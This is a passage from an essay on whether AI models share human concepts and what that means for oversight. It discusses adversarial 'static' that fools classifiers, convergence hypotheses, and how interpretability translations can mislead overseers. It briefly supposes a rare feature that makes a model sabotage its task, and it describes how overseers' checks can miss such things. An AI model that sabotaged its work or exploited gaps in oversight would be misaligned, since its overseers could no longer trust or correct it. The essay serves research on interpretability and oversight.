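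These sets include static, but they also come close to ordinary photographs, so an attacker can move a photograph into one with a change too small to notice. Salvatore and colleagues expect language models to have similar sets of gibberish text, and they cite work that used such text to attack these models.

The same problem can arise without an attacker when one system is trained to produce a particular response in another. Feather and colleagues warn about using models to enhance signals. For instance, an engineer might train a program to clean up recordings until a speech network recognises the words. If the network responds to some kinds of noise as it does to speech, the program could produce recordings that the network recognises but that are no clearer to a listener.

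Static can also affect how researchers describe a network. To show what a part of a network responds to, they often generate a picture that activates it strongly, and they commonly add a preference for smooth or natural-looking images. When Feather and colleagues added such a preference, people recognised more of the metamers, though still far fewer than natural photographs. This preference makes the pictures easier to name by hiding some of the mismatch that an overseer would want to know about.

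An overseer who wants to predict errors on ordinary photographs can mostly ignore these sets. But they could be the most important thing to check if a person or program is searching for inputs that get a particular response from the model.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training reduces this mismatch more than the other methods Feather and colleagues tried on standard networks. It made the metamers of every vision network they tested easier for people to recognise, while training with random changes of the same size did not. Other networks also recognised these metamers more often, which suggests that the training removed some of the original network's peculiarities. For hearing networks, altering the internal representation of sound frequencies worked better than altering the sound wave itself.

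It is not clear why adversarial training reduces this mismatch. The training teaches a network to ignore differences that people ignore. Metamers reveal the opposite error, in which the network ignores differences that people notice, and correcting one error need not correct the other. Feather told MIT News in 2023 that "we don't really know why it has that effect".

A network's resistance to attacks also does not reliably predict how well people recognise its metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31, which could be due to chance. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that resisted attacks about equally well. People recognised metamers much more often from the version that filtered out fine detail before shrinking its internal images than from the version whose first stage was modelled on the visual cortex.

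Salvatore and colleagues found that the most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250, down from about 3,000 for the standard network but still some 25 times the figure for photographs. A few samples from these networks looked like real animals. In one network that withstood 71% of attacks, the recognisable classes were horse, dog and deer, with ratios between 80 and 140. Another network withstood 43% of attacks, but its ratios were all above 1,300 and its samples looked like noise. However, Salvatore and colleagues judged the samples by eye, and Feather and colleagues found that informal impressions did not reliably predict how people would do in an experiment.

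Adversarially trained networks also still differ from people in what they can distinguish. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) altered photographs to change the overall pattern of activations at one layer of such a network. They adjusted the change until eight people could only just tell the altered image from the original. The images had to change more before people noticed when the researchers targeted the first layer than when they targeted later layers. The early layer therefore seems to register differences that people miss. The metamer test could not have revealed this, because it detects only differences that a network has discarded.

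Ilyas and colleagues found that adversarial training, which produces these gains, also lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. An overseer may accept the lower accuracy in a network that attackers are likely to target, but it is harder to justify in one that only receives images from a trusted camera.

### Training on human judgements of similarity

Another approach is to teach a network which things people consider alike. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people choose the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models choose the cat, apparently because of superficial features such as texture and background colour.

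*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, November 2025) describes an attempt by Google DeepMind researchers to correct this. They had 4.7 million human answers to questions of this kind, but these covered only 1,854 images. Training large networks directly on so few images makes them memorise the images and lose other skills, so the researchers froze an existing network and trained only a small addition to it. This raised its agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing gives 33%, and people's own disagreements limit any model to about 67%. The researchers then used this "teacher" network to answer 10 million new questions about ImageNet photographs and trained other networks on its answers.

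The test compared the original and retrained networks with new judgements from 473 people. For broad comparisons between unlike things, the original networks agreed with the majority answer 36% to 57% of the time, and the retrained ones 66% to 69%. An individual person agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time. The retrained networks could do better than an individual because they had learned something close to an average opinion, while each person also has individual tastes. For finer comparisons within one category, the retrained networks scored 59% to 63%, slightly below the human figure of 66%.

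The retrained networks also got better at learning new categories from a single example of each in 32 of 40 cases. Their accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on natural photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them. These results compare favorably with those of adversarial training.

Muttenthaler and colleagues note that their models ignore the context of a judgement, that people in different cultures may judge differently, and that human judgements contain mistakes which engineers may not want to copy. Overseers have a further reason for caution because the training questions and the main tests all used natural images, with no metamers or small adversarial changes. A network could learn to place cats near foxes and away from starfish while still accepting static as a cat, since nothing in the training would penalise that. Someone would need to run the metamer test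 on these networks before treating them as a remedy for this mismatch.

### When two meanings of "cat" agree on every photograph

Suppose a person and a network agree on which of 10,000 photographs show cats. A standard statistical rule then gives 95% confidence that they disagree on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 photographs of the same kind. The test doesn't measure whether they agree about images that look like static, because it included none, so the two could agree on every ordinary photograph and still apply "cat" to very different sets of images.

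Every photograph in the test fits both "cat" and "cat or certain kinds of static", which makes this an instance of Goodman's problem of "green" and "grue". To choose between the two descriptions, an overseer would need inputs on which they differ, rather than more photographs of the same kind. Finding such inputs efficiently usually requires the network's weights, so an auditor who can see only the network's answers would have a much harder time discovering what else it classifies as "cat".

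This gives premise 4 some support, though less than the size of the sets might suggest. "Cat" accurately describes what the network picks out among photographs, and an overseer who uses that label only for photographs will rarely go wrong. But it is a badly wrong description of everything the network accepts. "Cat or certain kinds of static" is closer to the truth, but it doesn't tell the overseer whether the network will accept a particular piece of static. At present, the only way to find out is to run the network on it.

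## Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts

A network that classifies static as a cat may just have learned badly. If all capable learners arrive at the same concepts, perceptual mismatch should shrink as models improve, which would remove part of the oversight problem. Two hypotheses would justify that expectation. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that neural networks increasingly agree on which things are similar, and the natural abstraction hypothesis holds that a limited set of concepts is useful to almost any capable agent. The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis instead attributes shared concepts to shared circumstances, so models would not necessarily become more humanlike as they improve.

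### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that networks are converging on one statistical model of reality, even when their training data and purposes differ. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the networks supposedly recover the events behind them.

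The mathematical argument starts from an idealised world of separate events. A learner places two things close together if they occur together more often than chance would predict, which pointwise mutual information measures:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Suppose cows appear in 5% of scenes, grass in 20%, and both in 4%. If cows and grass were unrelated, both would appear in only 1% of scenes. They appear together four times as often as that, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln 4, or about 1.39. If every scene has exactly one photograph and one caption, and no two scenes share either, these frequencies are the same in images and in text. An image model and a text model would then learn the same similarities.

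Real captions don't meet that condition, since "a cow in a field" fits thousands of photographs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also accept that a photograph can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that two models will agree only as far as their inputs carry the same information. Within that limit, they expect larger and more general models to agree more, because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and because large networks are better at finding the best representation and tend to prefer simple solutions.

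One way to measure agreement between two models is to check whether they have the same nearest neighbours for each item. Suppose a vision model places a photograph of a fox closest to photographs of a wolf, a dog and a cat. A language model places the fox's caption closest to the captions for the dog, the cat and a chicken. Two of the three neighbours match, so the fox scores 2/3. The overall score is the average over all the photographs.

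Huh and colleagues compared models' ten nearest neighbours using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16. Although this is well above the 0.01 expected by chance, it means the models shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining disagreement was noise or a sign of major differences.

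### Tests of convergence at larger scale

A collection of 1,024 images is small enough that an image's nearest neighbour may not be much like it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million. The score for neighbours shared between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every twelve images. With enough pictures of cars, the nearest neighbour in the vision model might be a car in the same pose, while the nearest in the language model is a caption about the same make of car.

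Part of this fall comes from the measure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that an image's ten nearest neighbours out of 15 million are much closer to it than its ten nearest out of 1,024, so the larger test measures finer distinctions. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, the score stayed stable. But even with few neighbours, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections. Two models of the same type can therefore agree on fine distinctions, while image and text models agree on broad categories but arrange the members of a category differently.

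Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models to see whether the upward trend continues in newer ones. On benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge, the strongest recent models agreed with vision models less than the old trend predicted. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to plain text prediction. All these comparisons used one family of vision models, so better vision models might still raise the score.

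Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, questioned a different kind of evidence. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares all the similarities between inputs at once instead of only the nearest neighbours. Wide networks get higher CKA scores even when their activations are unrelated. Deep networks have more layers to compare, so the best-matching pair of layers is more likely to score well by luck. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, found a threshold τ that few shuffled scores exceeded, and replaced each real score s with

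(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or with zero if s was below τ. Before this correction, CKA scores rose with language ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, while for the nearest-neighbour measure it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which things are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

But the correction can hide a trend. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40. The corrected scores are 0.25 and about 0.17, so the larger model now scores lower. Shi and colleagues found this reversal in the LLaMA-1 family, where the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. The reversal did not occur when they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair. They therefore consider it an open question whether networks are converging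 on the whole pattern of similarities.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compares models' minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs, and reports that agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models shared joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so this test mostly repeats the earlier one.

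Better similarity measures would still not settle what a network's concept covers. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) relates this to the disjunction problem, a philosophical puzzle about why a mental state represents one thing rather than either that thing or something easily confused with it. Neither similarity scores nor accuracy on photographs can show whether a network's concept is "cat" or "cat or certain kinds of static".

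### When one agent's concept must have a counterpart in another's

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that a wide variety of minds will converge on many of the same abstractions. An abstraction here is a short summary that keeps the information useful for prediction, such as the temperature of a gas, which replaces the positions and speeds of its molecules.

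Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when one agent's concept must be expressible in terms of another's. They treat a concept as a latent, a variable that an agent uses to explain its observations. Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂. The result requires three conditions:

1. Agreement on observables: Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
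2. Mediation: each agent's latent Λ explains everything that connects X₁ and X₂, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
3. Redundancy: either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out Alice's latent.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's latent, whatever Bob's is. Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse, that without redundancy Alice has no such guarantee.

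For example, suppose two photographs show the same animal, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Each photograph has a background of grass or snow, chosen independently. Both photographs show a cat half the time, whereas unrelated photographs would do so a quarter of the time. Alice explains this correlation with the latent "which animal it is". Once the animal is known, one photograph gives no further information about the other, so the latent satisfies mediation. Either photograph reveals the animal, so it also satisfies redundancy.

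Bob might instead use the entire content of the first photograph as a latent, with four values: cat on grass, cat on snow, dog on grass and dog on snow. This also explains the connection between the photographs, and Alice can recover "cat" by combining the first two values. Any latent that left the animal uncertain would not explain the connection, so Bob must have Alice's concept in some form.

The guarantee holds in only one direction, because Bob's latent includes the first background, which Alice cannot work out from the animal. If Alice is an overseer and Bob is a model, a natural human concept must be recoverable from the model's variables, but those variables may also contain information that is not part of the human concept.

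A coin of unknown bias shows why redundancy matters. The bias explains any connection between two tosses, but one toss doesn't reveal the bias. If Bob used the result of the first toss as a latent, Alice could not recover the bias from it. With two batches of 1,000 tosses, either batch gives almost the same estimate of the bias, so redundancy nearly holds.

The proof allows for such small errors. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that knowing one batch of tosses leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails came up more often in the other. For comparison, a fair toss has 1 bit. Their theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority in a batch.

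Agreement on observables is the condition most in doubt for people and image classifiers. A person and a classifier make very different predictions about an image of a panda with a faint pattern added. They might still agree about ordinary photographs, in which case the guarantee would cover only those. The theorem also establishes only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents must still work out which words refer to which latents.

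### Whether abstractions depend on the observer

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that minds share abstractions because the minds are alike, not because the world favours certain abstractions. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", even if it is otherwise identical to one with a colour camera.

The post's best example compares two programs that see the same board but are scored differently. The board has 36 squares, each black or white, and both programs can make the same moves and have the same limited memory. The first program scores points for black squares in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, so it would probably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". The second scores points for white squares around the edge and black ones in the middle, so it would probably develop "edge" and "middle". Without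 a limit on memory, a program could just list what to do with each square and use none of these concepts.

A reply to the post, apparently Wentworth's, accepts that weak or narrow systems may use different abstractions, but maintains that a given world has a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions. It argues that a system needs nearly all of them to be both general and highly capable, because without them it would either make wrong predictions or need enormous amounts of computation. It also argues that a system's senses matter less as it becomes more capable. For example, people cannot see radio waves or ultraviolet light, but both became useful concepts as human science advanced.

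This is a reasonable answer to the camera example, and the history of ultraviolet supports it. The board game is a harder case, because the game gives neither program any reason to become more general. Another commenter suggests putting both programs on the same board, where each would need the other's concepts to predict its moves. That would restore convergence, but only because each program would be part of the other's environment.

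The reply also makes the hypothesis difficult to test on present models, since a defender can attribute any mismatch to the model being too narrow or not yet capable enough. Under this reply, it would still count against the hypothesis if broadly capable systems with different goals and constraints failed to converge. To apply this test, researchers would have to decide in advance how capable a system must be.

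### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that two learners develop similar representations where their constraints overlap. These constraints are a learner's senses, training data, goals and resources, which determine its Umwelt. They allow that some representations may be universal, such as that of a solid obstacle, which sight, touch and echolocation can all reveal. But they doubt that there is one best representation of the world, and predict that a bee with a larger brain and more data would still not represent things as a person does.

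| Hypothesis | Why learners share concepts | What happens as models improve | What the remaining differences are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platonic representation | They model the same reality | They agree more and more | Missing information or imperfect learning |
| Natural abstraction | A limited set of concepts makes prediction cheap and accurate | Broadly capable models use nearly all of the set | Mostly signs of narrow or weak systems |
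| Umwelt representation | Their circumstances overlap | They agree more only where circumstances overlap | Systematic effects of different circumstances |

Growing agreement between today's models does little to show which of these three hypotheses is right. As Bosch and colleagues point out, people took the photographs, chose the categories and designed the networks, so all three predict considerable agreement. Huh and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own evidence, which is that researchers often try to build systems that perform as people do.

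Vision models and language models each arrange fine detail in a consistent way, but the two ways differ. If the differences were random errors, two language models should disagree with each other about as much as they disagree with a vision model. Koepke and colleagues compared how models rank the distances between images within a single category, such as one breed of dog. Language models from different families had rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with one another. Agreement between vision and language models reached 77% to 85% of the level that vision models reached among themselves within a category, and only 51% to 58% across all categories.

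A defender of the Platonic view could attribute the limited agreement to captions that leave out what the picture shows. Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to 500 words. Agreement rose with caption length at first but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement among models of the same type. This favours the Umwelt view for present models, although even 500 words leave out much of what is in a photograph.

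Metamers give mixed evidence on whether different networks learn the same concepts. Feather and colleagues found that most networks' late-stage metamers are largely unrecognizable to other networks, which suggests that the errors are specific to each network. But Ono and colleagues found that networks with related designs ignore similar differences, so some errors may be systematic. The same network could have both kinds of error.

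The Umwelt view has its own weakness, because almost any result can seem to fit it. A proponent can explain agreement between two models by a constraint they share, and disagreement by a constraint they don't. Bosch and colleagues propose making the view testable by training models under much more varied conditions, including neglected senses such as smell and echolocation, and finding out which constraints determine whether models agree. Convergence between a model trained on echoes and one trained on photographs would be much better evidence for a universal representation than convergence between two models trained on internet data.

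### Everyday, theoretical and specialised concepts

Convergence may depend on the kind of concept. Del Rivo, in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, distinguishes perceptual concepts, such as "dog", "table" and "round", from theoretical concepts about the basic structure of reality, as in physics and mathematics. A third kind, specialised concepts, are those that people invent for an activity, such as the pawn in chess. Del Rivo expects perceptual concepts to stay shared, because the best way to predict what counts as a dog may be to use the features that people use. Del Rivo expects theoretical concepts to diverge as AI systems improve on human theories, just as people have replaced most of ancient Greek physics but kept much the same idea of a dog. Specialised concepts should also diverge, because AI systems will invent new ones for tasks that nobody has yet thought of.

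Evidence from image classifiers makes the first prediction doubtful. Classifiers already recognise most dogs using faint features and fine detail that people do not use, and some also classify static as a dog. Del Rivo's prediction applies only once a system can reliably pick out what the human concept covers, and a classifier that a faint pattern can fool has not reached that point. Adversarial training moves some networks closer to that point, but Subramanian and colleagues found that it also moves them further from the detail that people use.

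The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expects something close to the reverse for theoretical concepts. In a comment on Wentworth's post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he says he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects concepts about possible actions to differ more, and concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings to differ most. One of his examples of the last kind is "easy to understand", which depends on who is trying to understand.

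These predictions partly concern different things. The electron is part of a theory that people have already written about, while Del Rivo is thinking of physics that nobody has invented yet. Even then, a concept that diverges from human ones may not be hard to explain. A model's new physics might come with equations and predictions that people could study, as they did with ultraviolet, whereas a classifier's concept of a cat comes with neither.

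### Language models and human text

Language models are more likely than image classifiers to share human concepts, because they learn mainly from text that people wrote. A language model has to predict what people write, and it works with the same words they use.

Text contains traces of human perception. Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that models trained only on text represent similarities between colours in much the way people see them. Text can carry this information because people write about similar colours, such as orange and red, in similar contexts. It would carry much less information of this kind about ultraviolet, which few people write about as a colour.

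Similarity between language models is weaker evidence that they share human concepts. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that they represented inputs similarly but reasoned differently. Untrained networks were more alike (a CKA score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Untrained networks have not learned any concepts, so their shared design must account for much of the similarity.

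A model can also have a human concept without relying on it. One commenter on Wentworth's post compares a model to an actor who plays a serial killer convincingly without feeling any urge to kill. A model might represent what people mean by "kindness" well enough to write about it, while something else determines what the model does. Training on human text makes it likely that a model has human concepts, but it may also have others. Subliminal learning shows that language models pick up regularities that readers would not notice, such as a preference hidden in lists of numbers.

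### What overseers could rely on

If convergence is partial, overseers can reasonably expect a model to have some counterpart to a broad, common human concept. A method that finds this counterpart in one model may well work in similar models. Overseers should be more careful near the concept's boundaries. A model and an overseer might both class deleting a customer database as destructive and correcting a typo as harmless, yet disagree about deleting an old log file. Obvious examples would not reveal that disagreement, so a test needs borderline cases, preferably ones the model and the overseer are likely to rank differently.

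The concepts that matter most for safety may be among those that different learners are least likely to share. Yudkowsky thinks the concepts of human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) depend heavily on how the mind that holds them works. Wentworth is more hopeful, but sees about a 10% to 20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right that advanced AI will use fundamentally different concepts where it matters. In that case, Wentworth expects interpretability to provide at best "some weak correlative heuristics" that fail in new situations.

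Even if every concept on an overseer's list had an exact counterpart in the model, the model could still use variables that the list does not cover, just as Bob's latent includes a background that Alice's leaves out.

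## What it means to translate a model's concept into a human one

Whether a model shares a human concept depends partly on how much agreement we require. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim (2023) pictures machine concepts and human concepts as two overlapping circles, M and H. People can describe the concepts in the overlap. The rest of M contains concepts that only machines have, and Kim expects these to produce surprising behaviour. One example is move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Go players can perhaps explain that move in pages of detail, but they don't know how to generalise it.

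People from different cultures have a milder version of this problem. The Korean word *jeong* means an attachment that is stronger than liking, weaker than love, never romantic and always slow to develop. That description is accurate, but Kim thinks a listener would have to learn a lot about Korean culture to really understand the word.

Kim argues that researchers went wrong by treating M and H as the same. Many of them explained image classifiers with saliency maps, which score each pixel by its importance to the classifier's answer. In 2018 Kim and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and found that the maps looked almost the same. People could read the maps easily, but a map that looks almost the same for an untrained network can't reveal much about what the trained one learned.

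A concept can seem to be in the overlap of the two circles even though the person and the machine apply the same word to different things. For example, a classifier and a person might agree on every photograph of a cat, but the classifier might label static as a cat too. H also varies from person to person. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of "intraepithelial", which may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to a patient.

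### Three strengths of translation

A translation pairs something inside the model, such as a direction in its activations, with a human concept. One can require more or less agreement between the two:

1. Agreement on ordinary cases: they match on inputs like those the model normally receives.
2. Agreement under interventions: they still match when someone deliberately changes one thing at a time, even if this produces combinations that rarely occur.
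3. Agreement on all inputs: they match on everything the model could receive, including static.

Marconato and colleagues give a formal account of agreement under interventions. They imagine a person with a set of knobs, each controlling one property of a scene, such as an object's colour or shape. The person turns the knobs and watches the model's internal variables. A variable m can take the name of a property g if

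m = μ(g, n)

where n is random noise and μ meets two conditions. While g stays fixed, m must not change when the person turns the other knobs. As g increases, the average value of m must always rise or always fall, so that the person can anticipate what the knob will do.

A translation of a model's variable into a human concept can hold in ordinary cases and fail under interventions. Suppose a camera in a steelworks photographs metal bars, and an overseer wants to know whether a model represents their temperature. The model has a variable m = T + 500p, where T is the temperature in degrees Celsius, and p is 1 if the bar is painted red and 0 if not. The steelworks never paints its bars, so m equals the temperature in ordinary photographs. A probe that predicts temperature from m would score perfectly, and the overseer would label the variable "temperature". But if someone paints a 200-degree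 bar red, m rises to 700, the same value as for an unpainted bar at 700 degrees.

Another model has a variable that equals 1.8T + 32, the bar's temperature in Fahrenheit, for every image of a bar, painted or not. This variable meets both conditions. But when the overseer shows the model static, the variable is 1,300, which would mean a bar at about 704 degrees Celsius. There is no bar in the static, so this translation holds under interventions but not on all inputs.

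Real networks make mistakes like the one with the paint. Marconato and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network learned to report the shape and size of a small white figure. The training labels for both were correct, but the figure was always in the centre of the image. When the researchers moved the figure towards the corners, the "shape" and "size" variables also carried information about its position. More labels of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, because the position never varied in training.

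Seeing a model's variable respond to changes in the world doesn't show how the model reasons with that variable. A person knows that heating metal changes its colour, but a model might compute temperature and colour separately from a photograph of a metal bar. Heating the bar and photographing it again would change both variables. But if an experimenter raised the temperature variable inside the model, the colour variable would stay the same. To rule this out, Marconato and colleagues would require a causal abstraction, in which changing a variable inside the model has the same consequences as changing the matching human concept.

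If a model mixes 20 yes-or-no concepts together in its variables, Marconato and colleagues estimate that matching those variables to the concepts could take as many as 2^20 labelled examples, or about a million. If each variable already corresponds to one concept, about 20 interventions are enough.

Overseers don't always need the strongest kind of agreement. People communicate well enough with slightly different meanings, and a model that sorts apples may need to share the human concept of "red" but not of "blue". But an overseer who wants to predict how a model will behave in a new situation needs at least agreement under interventions, because new situations often separate things that used to occur together.

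### What "no accurate description" could mean

Even when no familiar word fits a feature, there may be another way to describe it. Premise 4 could mean that the feature has no description at all, no short description, or no description a person could learn to use.

If the weights are available, every feature can be described in some way, because the weights and the arithmetic specify exactly when it will be active. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that researchers know everything about a network at this level and still do not understand it.

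Whether a feature has a short description depends on how much precision the overseer needs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. For example, "cat" may be precise enough for photographs, but a description that also covered the static might be too long to use.

A concept is alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense if people could not learn it even with effort and a good explanation. *Jeong* is not alien in this sense, because an English speaker could learn it.

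According to the strong form of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism, nothing important to a model's behaviour depends on alien concepts, at least for minds within some "explanatory complexity class", assuming people have unlimited time, good explanations and aids to memory and thought. They compare this to the result that any general-purpose computer can run any other's programs, given enough time and memory. Perhaps any sufficiently general mind can likewise understand any other.

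However, a person can run a program without understanding it. Someone could in principle work through a language model's arithmetic with pencil and paper, though at one multiplication per second, a model with 8 billion weights would take about 250 years to process a single word. The person would then know the resulting numbers but might still have no idea what any feature responds to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also leave the complexity class for others to define. Until someone does, a defender of the principle could dismiss any counterexample by saying the model was outside the class.

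The weak form, that people can understand most of a model's important behaviour, is easier to test but may not be enough for safety. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that "most" could mean the share of variation explained. An explanation could account for 99% of the variation and still omit a feature that is active in one conversation in a million and makes the model sabotage its task.

### When too many translations fit

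Overseers can also have the opposite problem, where so many translations fit a model that finding one means little. For example, suppose Tom is a cat and Rex is a dog. The sentences "Tom is a cat" and "Rex is not a cat" are both true on the obvious interpretation, but they are also both true if "Tom" refers to Rex, "Rex" refers to Tom, and "cat" means dog. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used swaps like this to argue that no number of true sentences can settle what their words refer to.

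Anyone who searches a network for a translation that makes people's answers true faces the same difficulty. It could also arise in training a direct translator, which would report the model's own picture of the world in human terms.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect this to the older question of what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a particular computation. An early answer required only a mapping from the system's states to a program's states, so that changes in one followed changes in the other. Critics objected that such mappings are so easy to find that even a rock would qualify. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a stricter rule, that the system must divide into parts that affect one another as the parts of the program do. Geiger and colleagues make this rule precise with causal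 abstraction, which requires that changing part of the system have the same effect as changing the matching part of the program.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) showed that even this rule excludes almost nothing if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. One of the paper's tasks is to complete a story in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right answer is "Juana". A simple algorithm for such stories uses one internal variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name.

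To test whether a network uses this algorithm, the researchers use a reversible map φ, which turns an activation into a new list of numbers. One part of the list is supposed to hold the algorithm's variable. They replace that part with the same part from another story and convert the list back into an activation:

h′ = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h₁), φ(h₂)))

Here h₁ and h₂ are the activations for the two stories, and the network continues from h′. Kristi was named second in the mango story. If the giver was named first in the other story, the algorithm predicts that the network's answer will change from "Juana" to "Kristi". The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer.

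Sutter and colleagues proved that, under a few technical conditions, for any algorithm and any network that solves the task, some map gives a perfect score. The two most important conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every possible answer can be reached from some activation at each layer. The map can then act as a very large lookup table. Since each activation identifies its input, the map can pair it with whatever the algorithm would output after a swap, and return an activation that produces that output. The match would then depend on the map, and we could learn nothing from it about how the network works.

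In practice too, the method has given convincing results for networks that hadn't learned the task, as the saliency maps did. With flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues got scores of 100% on stories like this from language models with random weights. They could also match the algorithm to trained models that were too small to have learned the task.

### Restricting the translation

One way to exclude spurious translations is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the space of activations but not bend it. In the largest model Sutter and colleagues tested, a flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model began to learn the task at about 3,000 steps. A linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance. But allowing only linear maps is justified only if the model stores the relevant information along directions, and some models store some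 information in other ways. An overseer who allows more complicated maps has to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do that.

Overseers can also test the map on cases unlike those used to find it. In one experiment, the map failed when the test stories contained names it had not been trained on. Marconato and colleagues would also require that a person be able to follow the map and anticipate its effects, since a perfect causal match could still be too complicated for anyone to understand.

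One way to avoid ambiguity about where a network represents a concept is to require each human-level variable to have its own group of variables in the network. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), agreement between two systems under all corresponding interventions doesn't necessarily show where the lower-level system represents each variable. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a circuit has four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two match, checks whether the last two match, and compares the results. Another circuit checks the first two and works out the final answer directly from all four. A simple reversible map turns either circuit into the other, but only the first has a separate part that checks the last two inputs.

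Even linear maps can mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical neuron added to an English language model. Its value is −1 for sentences about a man and +1 for sentences about a woman, and it has no effect on anything else. Another direction in the model controls whether it writes "is" or "are". Suppose singular subjects have a value of −0.5 along this direction, and the model writes "are" whenever the value is positive. A sentence about a man then has the coordinates (−1, −0.5), and a sentence about a woman has (1, −0.5).

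A linear map can pick out the diagonal between these two directions. The sentences differ by (2, 0), and the part of that difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Replacing the diagonal part of the man's sentence with the diagonal part of the woman's therefore gives (0, 0.5), which makes the model write "are" after "the man". An overseer might conclude that the model uses gender to choose its verbs, although the gender neuron has no effect on that choice.

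*Parasite Features* reports such features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. In the imagined case, an overseer could expose the error by changing only the gender neuron and seeing that the verb stayed the same. In a real model, the overseer would first have to work out which directions the map had combined. The theorem on natural latents would not help, because it doesn't distinguish the correct translation from the spurious ones.

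### Davidson's argument against untranslatable schemes

In his 1974 essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the idea of a wholly untranslatable set of concepts makes no sense. Suppose explorers meet a creature that makes noises. To interpret the noises, they have to work out at the same time what the creature means and what it believes. They can start only by assuming that most of its beliefs are true. On that assumption, a noise it makes whenever it rains probably has something to do with rain. If they could translate none of the noises, they would have no reason to think the noises were a language.

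Davidson argued that our understanding of what it is for a sentence to be true always depends on translation. For example, we understand what makes a foreign sentence about snow true by saying, in our own language, that snow is white. This was his answer to the objection that the creature's sentences could be true even if nobody could translate them.

If Davidson is right, a model could not have only alien concepts. But interpretability researchers, unlike the explorers, can locate a feature, remove it and measure how much worse the model's predictions become, without translating it. This evidence may not show that the feature is a concept in Davidson's sense, but it shows that the model relies on something the overseer cannot describe.

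Davidson was also sceptical of partial failure, for a different reason. If the explorers could translate most but not all of what the creature says, Davidson thought there would be no clear way to decide whether it had different concepts or just different beliefs. That may be true, but it makes little practical difference. If a model and an overseer disagree about which actions are "destructive", the overseer will make wrong predictions in either case. Partial failure is compatible with Davidson's main argument, which requires only that people can translate a good deal of what the model represents, and the part they cannot translate may still be the part that matters for safety.

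### Ants giving instructions to humans

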